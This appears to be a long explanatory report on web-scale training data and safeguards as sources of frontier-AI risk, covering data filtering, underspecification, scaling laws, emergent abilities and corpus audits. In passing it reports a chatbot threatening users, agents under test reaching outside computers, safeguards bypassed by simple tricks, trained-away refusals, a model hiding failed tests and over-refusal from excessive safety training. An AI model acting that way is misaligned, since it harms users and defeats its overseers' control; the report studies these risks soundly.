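# Internet-scale training data and weak safeguards as sources of risk in frontier AI development

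## What do "internet-scale data" and "safeguards" mean, and who calls them sources of risk?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer chooses a learning procedure and runs it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model's behaviour results from this process rather than from rules the developer writes by hand. The developer then adds safeguards, which are any measures that prevent, limit or detect harmful behaviour or harmful use of the model, during development or after release.

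Critics, governments and some AI developers see both the training data and the safeguards as sources of risk. They claim that a model trained on an enormous, loosely selected collection of web text is hard to predict, and that the engineering meant to keep such a model in check is weak relative to what the model can do. Either claim could be true without the other, and different evidence bears on each, though people often conflate them.

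### How a developer makes a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a web corpus, a stored collection of text or images from the internet, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. At each point in a document, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the penalty. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an untrained model, which guesses at random, starts with *p* near 1 in 128,000. By the end of pretraining, a model predicts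 the next word of a random document far better than a person can, according to the UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI*. The penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text, so false sentences in the corpus count as much as true ones.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of DeepSeek's two newest models was trained on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. If a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek estimates that its best model is about three to six months behind the leading ones, so its figure is a fair guide to corpus sizes at the frontier, though not a measurement of the largest. Token counts also vary somewhat with the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model designed partly for Korean, reports that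 the same training corpus comes to 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with any of the others tested.

Developers do a good deal of selection when they assemble "internet-scale" data. General web documents are the largest part of the Motif corpus, which also includes mathematics, source code, scientific material and machine-written question-and-answer pairs. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, describes a set of classifiers, small models that score each page for quality, including one meant to recover useful facts from pages that would otherwise rank as mediocre. This selection is loose because software does it by statistical score and no person could read more than a small fraction of the result. The filters in these descriptions also assess mainly quality, so a clear and accurate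 weapons manual might well pass. Developers concede that scale limits what screening can achieve. In the documentation for its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) lists public internet information and licensed data as its pretraining sources, and says that it screens out personal information but that some may remain because the corpus is so vast.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal). DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist starts by imitating worked examples, which the company's researchers write or generate, though a small share may come from what users typed. The specialist then goes through reinforcement learning,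 where it attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training strengthens those that scored above the group's average and weakens the rest. A simple rule or a test program scores answers that are easy to check, and the model itself grades the others against a written rubric. Finally, a single model learns to match the specialists by writing its own answers while training shifts its token probabilities towards the ones the specialists would have given.

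People choose post-training data far more carefully than the web corpus used in pretraining. But the UK government wrote in 2023 that models learn most of their core capabilities in pretraining, so post-training works on a model that the less carefully chosen data has already formed. Much of the worry about data rests on this imbalance.

Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. There are two main forms of release. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it, which lets the developer monitor traffic and withdraw access. Alternatively, it can publish the parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify, and no one can recall the copies. DeepSeek released V4 both ways on the same day in April 2026.

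### Stored web text and live internet access

Pretraining uses a stored copy of text, which in the Motif corpus stops at March 2026, so nothing the model produces while learning from it can alter a website. During reinforcement learning and evaluation, an agent might be able to alter one, because the developer may give it a browser or a command line connected to the internet.

Both arrangements can be described as "trained on the internet", but they differ in that stored text lets outsiders' writing change the model, while live access lets the model's actions affect outsiders. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, keeps the two in separate entries. Under data, it lists the difficulty of filtering large web scrapes, which leaves a model open to inaccurate or toxic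 material and to data poisoning, the deliberate placing of material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. According to the catalogue, thorough filtering is either very hard or discards a large share of the data. Under training, it lists restrictions on web access. A developer can make the connection read-only, for instance by blocking the type of request that submits forms, or can confine the system to a local network. The restrictions are there because a partly trained system might flood other people's servers with requests, or post harmful content before anyone has trained it not to.

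The remedies therefore differ. Better data filtering would not have closed the network connections involved in the 2026 incidents, when agents under test reached computers outside their developers' control. Even a perfect firewall would not remove a poisoned document from the training data.

### Where safeguards act

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, which uses keyword lists or classifiers to remove dangerous material, such as weapons instructions, from the corpus before training begins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes the practice of the large developers in this industry body, gives two reasons why filtering is not enough on its own. The first is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful, as knowledge of pathogens is for vaccines. The second is that a model may develop a dangerous ability by combining information from individually harmless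 documents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls filtering "deceptively difficult" and cites its cost, classifier errors and the number of languages on the web.

Other safeguards act during training. Developers show the model examples of requests to refuse, or reward answers that human raters prefer. They can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a particular piece of knowledge. These methods have known weaknesses. Raters make mistakes, and a model that learns to please them can learn flattery along with helpfulness. Erased knowledge often comes back after a modest amount of new training. Developers instil refusals during training, but the model refuses when a user makes a request, so it makes sense to count refusal training among the deployment safeguards.

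During development, safeguards are placed around the model. Containment means technical limits on what a model can reach or change while a company trains, tests or uses it, such as a sealed computing environment (a "sandbox"), narrow permissions or a restricted network. Monitoring means that software or staff watch what the model does and can stop it. Development is the least documented of the four places for safeguards. The Forum discusses sandboxing as one form of access control but leaves organisational security and safety culture out of its survey. Ziosi and colleagues also set security aside, but they list the rules for a company's internal use of its own models as an open problem. Employees can use a model before any outsider has seen it, so this gap covers a period when the safeguards built for customers may not yet be running.

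Deployment has the most kinds of safeguards. Classifiers scan what users send and what the model returns. Probes, which are simple detectors, check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Companies verify who their customers are, limit risky capabilities to some of them, and release models in stages. Nearly all of these safeguards work only if the company runs the model itself. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave out the filters and cheaply train away the refusals.

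Safety engineers in older fields prefer to make the product itself safe. The international guide that Ziosi and colleagues follow ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because a property of the product itself keeps working, while a guard can fail and a user can ignore instructions. By that reasoning, AI developers should focus first on the data and the model. But the Frontier Model Forum states that developers rely more on measures after deployment than on attempts to limit what a model knows, because they can implement and assess the later measures more reliably. This choice is defensible, since a guard of known strength may be worth more than a design change of unknown effect, but it means that much of the protection is in layers that a determined user encounters directly.

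The industry responds by using many layers of safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the same disguised request gets past both the model's refusal training and the classifier behind it, two layers give little more protection than one. The Forum therefore recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually.

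### What "source of risk" means

Risk managers use "source of risk" more modestly than people do in ordinary speech, where it nearly means "dangerous". Gipiškis and colleagues take their definition of risk from the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk source is an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". Because the definition requires only potential, a wet floor is a risk source even in a building that nobody enters.

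Ziosi and colleagues use the same family of standards to distinguish two kinds of risk source. Some are hazards, which have an inherent capacity to harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Others are harmless in themselves but produce risk through the way a system is built or run, and their examples include poor data quality and badly specified objectives. A web corpus belongs mostly in the second group. Weak safeguards also qualify, because the 2024 catalogue counts shortcomings in a protective measure as possible risk sources in their own right.

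The catalogue therefore has a low bar for inclusion. Gipiškis and colleagues intended it as a checklist, so that engineers overlook nothing, and they expressly decline to say that the entries are equally likely or severe. It even lists excessive safety training as a risk source, since that can make a model refuse harmless requests. Including web data in such a list does not prove that it makes AI dangerous.

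The claim about data is that training on a huge and loosely selected corpus does not settle how a model will behave in new situations, which raises the probability of harms nobody prepared for. This is partly because of what researchers call underspecification, where many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The claim about safeguards is that existing measures do not reduce the probability or severity of harm enough. Figures for these quantities are mostly missing. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become due. These thresholds are based on what a model could do and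 do not measure how likely the harm is.

### Who makes the claim

The UK government's 2023 paper is an early official statement of both concerns. Civil servants wrote it as a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit, and it was explicitly not government policy. On predictability, it contrasted ordinary software, for which developers write precise instructions, with frontier AI, for which they "merely specify a learning process" and get hundreds of billions of parameters that even they cannot interpret. On safeguards, it said that users had succeeded in bypassing them, often with simple tricks, that safety testing was ad hoc, and that adequate safety standards did not yet exist. It expected companies to under-invest in safety because each bears only part of the harm its model might cause, while competition pushes it to release. The paper's description of agents that got stuck in loops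 and failed at most tasks is now out of date, but its contrast between writing instructions and specifying a learning process still holds, as the DeepSeek pipeline shows.

Connor Leahy gave the worry its best-known image. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that in 2020 released The Pile, one of the early public text collections for training language models. He now campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI as US director of the non-profit ControlAI. In February 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users, he told *Time* magazine that stronger systems were not becoming less alien and that "we're putting a nice little mask on them with a smiley face". He said that an unexpected prompt makes the mask slip. The mask stands for post-training, and behind it is what pretraining produced. The image is weak evidence, because one chatbot's misbehavior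 fits several explanations, including hasty post-training. But it implies that post-training changes how a model behaves in familiar situations and leaves something different underneath, which experiments can check.

The most careful recent version comes from Ziosi and her 28 co-authors, in a paper hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They describe the evidence that frontier AI controls work as "severely limited", because many of the controls are new and some have no sustained record in real use. The paper does not show that safeguards in general fail, and a safeguard without a track record may turn out to work well. The paper is also not independent of the 2024 catalogue, since four people worked on both. Ziosi and her co-authors note that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every part.

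Some of the support for this concern comes from developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it an open question whether training a model to behave well can reliably overcome the known problems with robustness and with the goals a model learns. On the other side, the UK government's paper mentions unnamed experts who think some of these risks are overstated, and the Forum's own members work on the premise that layered safeguards can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

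## Why would loosely specified training data make a model harder to predict?

The concern about data rests on an argument about how training works. In full, it has five steps:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text. Nothing in the score depends on how the model would behave if someone put it to work.
2. Nobody writes down the behaviour wanted in each situation. Developers choose a corpus and a learning procedure, and later add examples and rewards that cover a small share of what users will ask.
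3. Many different models would fit the corpus equally well.
4. These models would behave differently in situations that the corpus does not settle, and accidents of training determine which of them the developer gets.
5. People give more capable models more varied work and more freedom, so these models meet more such situations.

Steps 1 and 2 describe standard practice, and hardly anyone disputes them. Steps 3 to 5 are claims about trained models, and any of them could be false, or true only to a harmless degree.

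### What the training score measures

The loss on a text of *n* tokens is the average of the −log *p* penalties that the model incurs on them:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. An untrained model with DeepSeek's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has a perplexity of 128,000 and a loss of about 11.8. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69.

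To see what this score leaves out, suppose that 70 of every 100 web pages about some herb claim that it cures cancer, and the other 30 deny it. A model that predicts "cures" with probability 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 at that word. A model that predicts the true statement with probability 0.99 has an average penalty of 3.23, more than five times as much, so training pushes it towards the false majority. (The best predictor of all would use the rest of the page to work out which kind of page it is, so pretraining need not destroy knowledge of the truth.)

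This is a reason to expect some bad behaviour, but not unpredictable behaviour. Every model trained on that corpus would learn roughly the same 70 per cent, which anyone could predict by counting the pages. The unpredictability must come from steps 3 and 4.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept back for testing. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. For instance, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Retraining that classifier would reproduce the fault, because the ink did help predict the diagnosis, whereas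 retraining with an underspecified pipeline may produce a different fault or no fault at all.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using 1,000 examples. Half are dangerous requests that contain an alarming word such as "kill", and half are harmless requests that contain no such word. The training could produce Model A, which recognises harmful purposes, or Model B, which recognises alarming words. Either model would sort all 1,000 examples correctly, as well as a held-out set of the same kind.

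Suppose models A and B perform equally well on training data in which each request's wording matches its purpose, but A has learned to judge purpose and B has learned to judge wording. They then receive 1,000 real requests. Wording and purpose agree in 900 of them, and both models handle these correctly. In another 60, a programmer wants to kill a frozen process, and in the remaining 40, someone politely asks for help poisoning a relative. Model A handles these correctly too, while Model B refuses the programmers and helps the poisoners. Even 100,000 training examples of the original kind would not have distinguished the models, but twenty examples in which wording and purpose disagree would have.

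Underspecification can occur even when the developer has chosen the right kind of model. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard equation, then fitted the same equation to the early case counts. Those counts determine only the growth rate, which is the daily transmission rate minus the daily recovery rate (one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious). As an illustration, a transmission rate of 0.4 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.25 with 20 infectious days. Yet about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 48 per cent at the peak of the second. In the researchers' own simulation, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on where the fitting procedure started.

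The same thing happens in trained networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

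Their closest case to a frontier model is BERT, an early Google language model with 340 million parameters. They pretrained it five times on the same text with different random seeds, then trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models scored about equally well, but they differed widely in how strongly they linked professions with gender, which nobody had specified. The correlation between a model's associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

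So steps 3 and 4 hold for models of this size. A good counterargument for frontier models is that a huge, varied corpus leaves less ambiguity about what a model will learn than a small one does. The web is full of pages about killing frozen processes, and a model that had learned only to spot alarming words would predict them badly. In this respect, the loose selection that critics complain about is an advantage, because cues that always occur together in a tidy dataset will sometimes occur separately in 33 trillion tokens.

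More training data doesn't fully solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, pretrained on far more pictures. It was more accurate on every test, but the standard deviation in accuracy between copies was still 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the standard test. A corpus of any size also helps little where few relevant documents exist. For example, people wrote most of the web before anyone had to decide what an AI agent should do with a stranger's password it finds halfway through a task.

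Underspecification makes a model hard to predict from its training recipe. But a developer releases one particular model and can test it directly, as hospitals test equipment whose design they do not understand. How much this helps depends on whether the tests include situations where the models that the recipe could have produced behave differently.

### The loss is highly predictable

The same training process that leaves behaviour unsettled produces one number with great regularity. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that a short formula, a scaling law, describes their final loss:

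L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A developer fits the five constants to small training runs, then uses them to predict the loss of a large one.

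Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a published chart. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the large model that Hoffmann's team trained to confirm their findings, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives:

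L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

That is a perplexity of about 7.2. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes roughly a hundred times as much computing, and it lowers the predicted loss to 1.89 and the perplexity to 6.6.

The constants are less reliable than the formula. With Hoffmann's own values, the prediction for Chinchilla is 1.92. Besiroglu and colleagues traced much of the published law's poor fit to rounding. Hoffmann's paper gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still prints the rounded figures. But the gap between 1.92 and 1.97 is under 3 per cent, and few engineering projects this expensive can forecast their main measurement so closely. This accuracy gives companies the confidence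 to pay for a large run before they know what it will produce.

### Why a predicted loss does not give a list of abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, that a developer can forecast a large model's loss well and still not know which specific things the model will be able to do. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

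Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises its probability for those tokens from under 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The model has in effect learned to add, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, but the average loss over the whole corpus falls by only 0.00005. The two sets of constants for the scaling law give predictions that differ by about a thousand times that amount.

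The best-known example from Ganguli and colleagues is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, the 13-billion version 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. On a broad exam of academic subjects, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30 per cent at every size below 6 billion parameters (guessing would score 25 per cent) and 60 per cent at 280 billion. A 2023 UK government paper also concluded that performance averaged over many tasks improves fairly predictably, but that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain.

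### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. Performance stayed at chance level until the model reached a certain size and then rose quickly. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). A dangerous ability could appear the same way, and tests on smaller models would give no warning.

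A year later Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has a five-token answer and gives credit only when all five tokens are right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per token the score is 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 59 per cent. The underlying skill grows steadily, but the reported score rises sharply. With partial credit, some of the jumps disappeared.

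This is a strong point about forecasting, because a finer measure can reveal an ability while it is still growing. It is weaker as reassurance, because the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for many dangerous tasks. For example, an attack on a computer system that is 80 per cent correct usually fails.

The choice of score does not explain every jump, either. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The ten models at each size differed only in their random starting parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The researchers tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, and it still rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The jump came at different times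 in different models, and some of the smaller ones never learned the task.

They then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model of this type has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the same model from just before it, and the earlier version could then do the task. So the jump reflected something the model had learned, and chance determined which of the models trained on the same data learned it. That fits the argument from underspecification. But the results also support a counterargument, since larger models learned the task earlier, and all ten succeeded at 160 million parameters and above. If the trend continues, chance should matter less for any given skill as models grow, although new and harder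 skills may then depend on it.

### Forecasts of abilities in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting has improved since the dispute began. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, predicted test scores directly from the amount of computing used in training. Its formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where *Q* is accuracy, adjusted for guessing, *C* is the computing budget, and the constants *A* and *α* differ from test to test. Fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing, with an average error of 2 percentage points across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

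Two limits matter for safety. First, a factor of 6.7 is a modest step, although the same paper notes that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing (success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew). Second, and more seriously, Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore extend the curve of an ability that small models already have, but it can't predict one that has yet to appear, which was the original worry.

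No single type of curve fits every task, because some scores improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. This method also starts from a known task with a record of scores.

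Post-training complicates all of these forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that models with similar pretraining budgets can end up with very different abilities, because post-training brings out skills that pretraining left latent. Its own method estimates the highest score a given budget is likely to allow, rather than the score a particular model will get. That estimate may be more useful for safety planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make sudden abilities easier to forecast, and that they still disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. This seems right. Researchers can now forecast an ability tolerably well over a moderate distance if they know to worry about it, but they still cannot forecast abilities that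 nobody has thought to test.

### A proposal to limit development by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using the predictable number to guard against abilities that are hard to predict. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he described pretraining as creating an AI with "hard-to-predict emergent capabilities" and the later stages as ways to draw those capabilities out. He also published figures that companies normally keep private, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on its internal code, which was not in their training data. The perplexities in this table are calculated from his figures.

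| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further "transformative capabilities", unspecified |

Pachocki, who heads research at a leading developer, wrote that he does not know what the abilities in the last row will be and that present tests may not cover them. He added that it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would arrive at the levels where they did. His account supports the central claim that Ganguli and colleagues made four years earlier.

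Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One milestone he suggested is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expects AI systems to speed up research on pretraining itself, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay. But The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

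A limit on perplexity is attractive because it works without anyone having to guess the next dangerous ability. It depends only on the assumption that large gains in prediction tend to bring large surprises. That assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is a handful of models from one company. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity and mathematical skill may have improved together because everything was improving at the time.

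Pachocki himself acknowledged several weaknesses, including that perplexity does not reflect progress made after pretraining, which could make a limit based on perplexity alone ineffective. thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, despite almost three years of progress between them. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still release a far more capable model, which is presumably why the proposal mentions other measurements.

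Comparing companies is also hard because they train and test on different text and split it into different tokens. The differing token counts for the Motif corpus show how much tokenization can matter. If two models predict the same text equally well overall, but the first model's tokenizer produces 15 tokens for every 12.5 the second's produces, a loss of 0.80 per token for the first equals 0.96 for the second. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead. This would remove the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need a shared set of test documents.

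The level would also be hard to set, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text, the *E* in the scaling law. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so a limit that looks cautious on the chart may not be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. As the herb example shows, a model can predict a false page very well.

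### From abilities to habits

Forecasts of test scores and limits on perplexity concern what a model can do. The worry about training data is at least as much about what a model tends to do when nobody has specified how it should behave. A developer could forecast a model's coding score to within 2 points and still not know whether the model will hide a failed test from the user who asked for the code. The loss is even less informative, since two models with the same loss can differ in whether they hide failed tests.

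For habits, then, step 4 needs evidence about actual language models. If choices about the corpus have lasting effects on the finished model, controlled pretraining experiments should show them. If those effects are predictable, someone should be able to read a dataset and say what misbehaviour will follow. A failure to predict the misbehaviour would matter more for the argument, because a developer can correct a bad influence it foresees.

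Step 5 accurately describes how people use these systems. Ganguli and colleagues recall AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any subject. Its designers meant to release a storyteller but in effect gave players access to the whole model. Agents that browse, write code and spend money widen the range of uses much further. But the number of failures depends on both how often a model meets an unfamiliar situation and how often it then goes wrong, and the argument by itself doesn't establish either rate. If unfamiliar situations become ten times as common and the failure rate in them falls twentyfold, the number of failures halves.

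## What is in the training data, and how much do developers know and disclose?

To correct a bad influence in a corpus, developers need to know what the corpus contains, and outsiders mostly can't check what frontier developers know. But a few groups publish everything they train on, and their records show how they built their corpora and how well they know what is in them.

### From crawl to corpus

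The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published an unusually full record of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute has released the data used to train them and the code that prepared it.

About three-quarters of the data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. The Olmo team started from 104 of these crawls, which run up to December 2024 and together contain 252.6 billion documents. Common Crawl visits many sites repeatedly, so the same page may appear dozens of times.

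The first step is to extract that page's text from its HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. A crude program also keeps menus, cookie notices and adverts. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), a simple method yielded about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a stricter program called Trafilatura yielded 45 billion.

Rule-based filters come next. They keep the puncture page if its address is not on a blocklist of spam and adult sites and its text is in English, made up mostly of letters, not too repetitive, and neither too short nor too long. These rules remove far more documents than all the later stages combined.

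The team then removes duplicates, starting with exact copies. After that it looks for near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. Comparing the remaining 12.8 billion documents pair by pair would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, so the program uses a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks each document into short runs of words, turns every run into a random-looking number by a fixed rule, and keeps the smallest number. For two documents with sets of runs *A* and *B*, the chance that their smallest numbers match is:

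|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of all their runs that appear in both. The smallest number in the combined set is equally likely to belong to any run, and the two minimums match only if that run is in both documents. If two versions of the puncture article have 900 runs in common and 100 that appear in only one of them, the chance is 0.9. Repeating the procedure with many different rules gives a good estimate of the overlap, and the team then directly compares only the likely matches. Finally, it removes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, keeping at least one copy of each.

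About 9.7 billion web documents remain, and the team uses only a third of them. One classifier sorts them into 24 topics and another scores their quality. The quality classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from material such as explanations on a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful answer, so both the puncture page and a clearly written page recommending a useless cancer cure would score well.

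To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each one predicted the right answers to test questions. Science and software make up a much larger share of the chosen mixture than of the web. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

| Stage | What it removes | Web documents left |
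|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl text | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | 84.6% of documents | 38.8 billion |
| Exact copies | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Choice by topic and quality | about 67% of documents | 3.15 billion |

Only about one in 80 of the original documents contributed text to the final mix. The mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, with 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and 6.9 per cent from computer code.

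### What the builders know

The Olmo team can state precisely what share of the training data comes from each source (Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04 per cent), and anyone can search the text. But the team knows individual documents only through its classifiers. To find personal data in the PDFs, for example, one model checks the first page of each for items such as government ID numbers, and another reads the first 5,000 characters to judge whether the document is meant for the public, like a conference paper, or private, like a bank statement. This check removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs, but it could easily miss an ID number on page 40 of a report.

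Apart from this check and the blocklist, the selection serves mainly to produce better test results from a given amount of computing.

Even a fully open corpus contains text whose origins are not fully public. After the main training run, the Olmo models train on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of which are synthetic (written or rewritten by a machine). Some are records of step-by-step reasoning by Google's Gemini models, whose training data is not public.

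It is uncertain how far closed companies follow the same recipe. According to *FLUX* (2026), which presents a new pipeline of this kind, the published methods for processing Common Crawl share largely the same core design. But the Olmo team's pool of cleaned English web text came to 8.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. To reach 33 trillion, a developer needs other languages, other sources, looser filters or a lot of repetition, and each of these changes what the model learns from.

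### What audits of open corpora found

Independent researchers have examined several older corpora. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues published an audit of C4, a collection of about 156 billion tokens that Google had made from a single web crawl from April 2019. They counted the text from each website, searched for questions from standard AI tests and looked at what Google's filters had removed. The largest single source was Google's patent site, and translation or scanning software had produced some of its text.

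Google's filter discarded every page that contained any entry on a list of "bad" words. Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into groups by subject, and only about 31 per cent fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine or law. The team estimated that the word list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English, compared with 6 per cent of those in White American English. The filter was meant to make the data safer, but it also reduced the share of African American English in the training data. The Olmo pipeline instead screens for adult material by web address.

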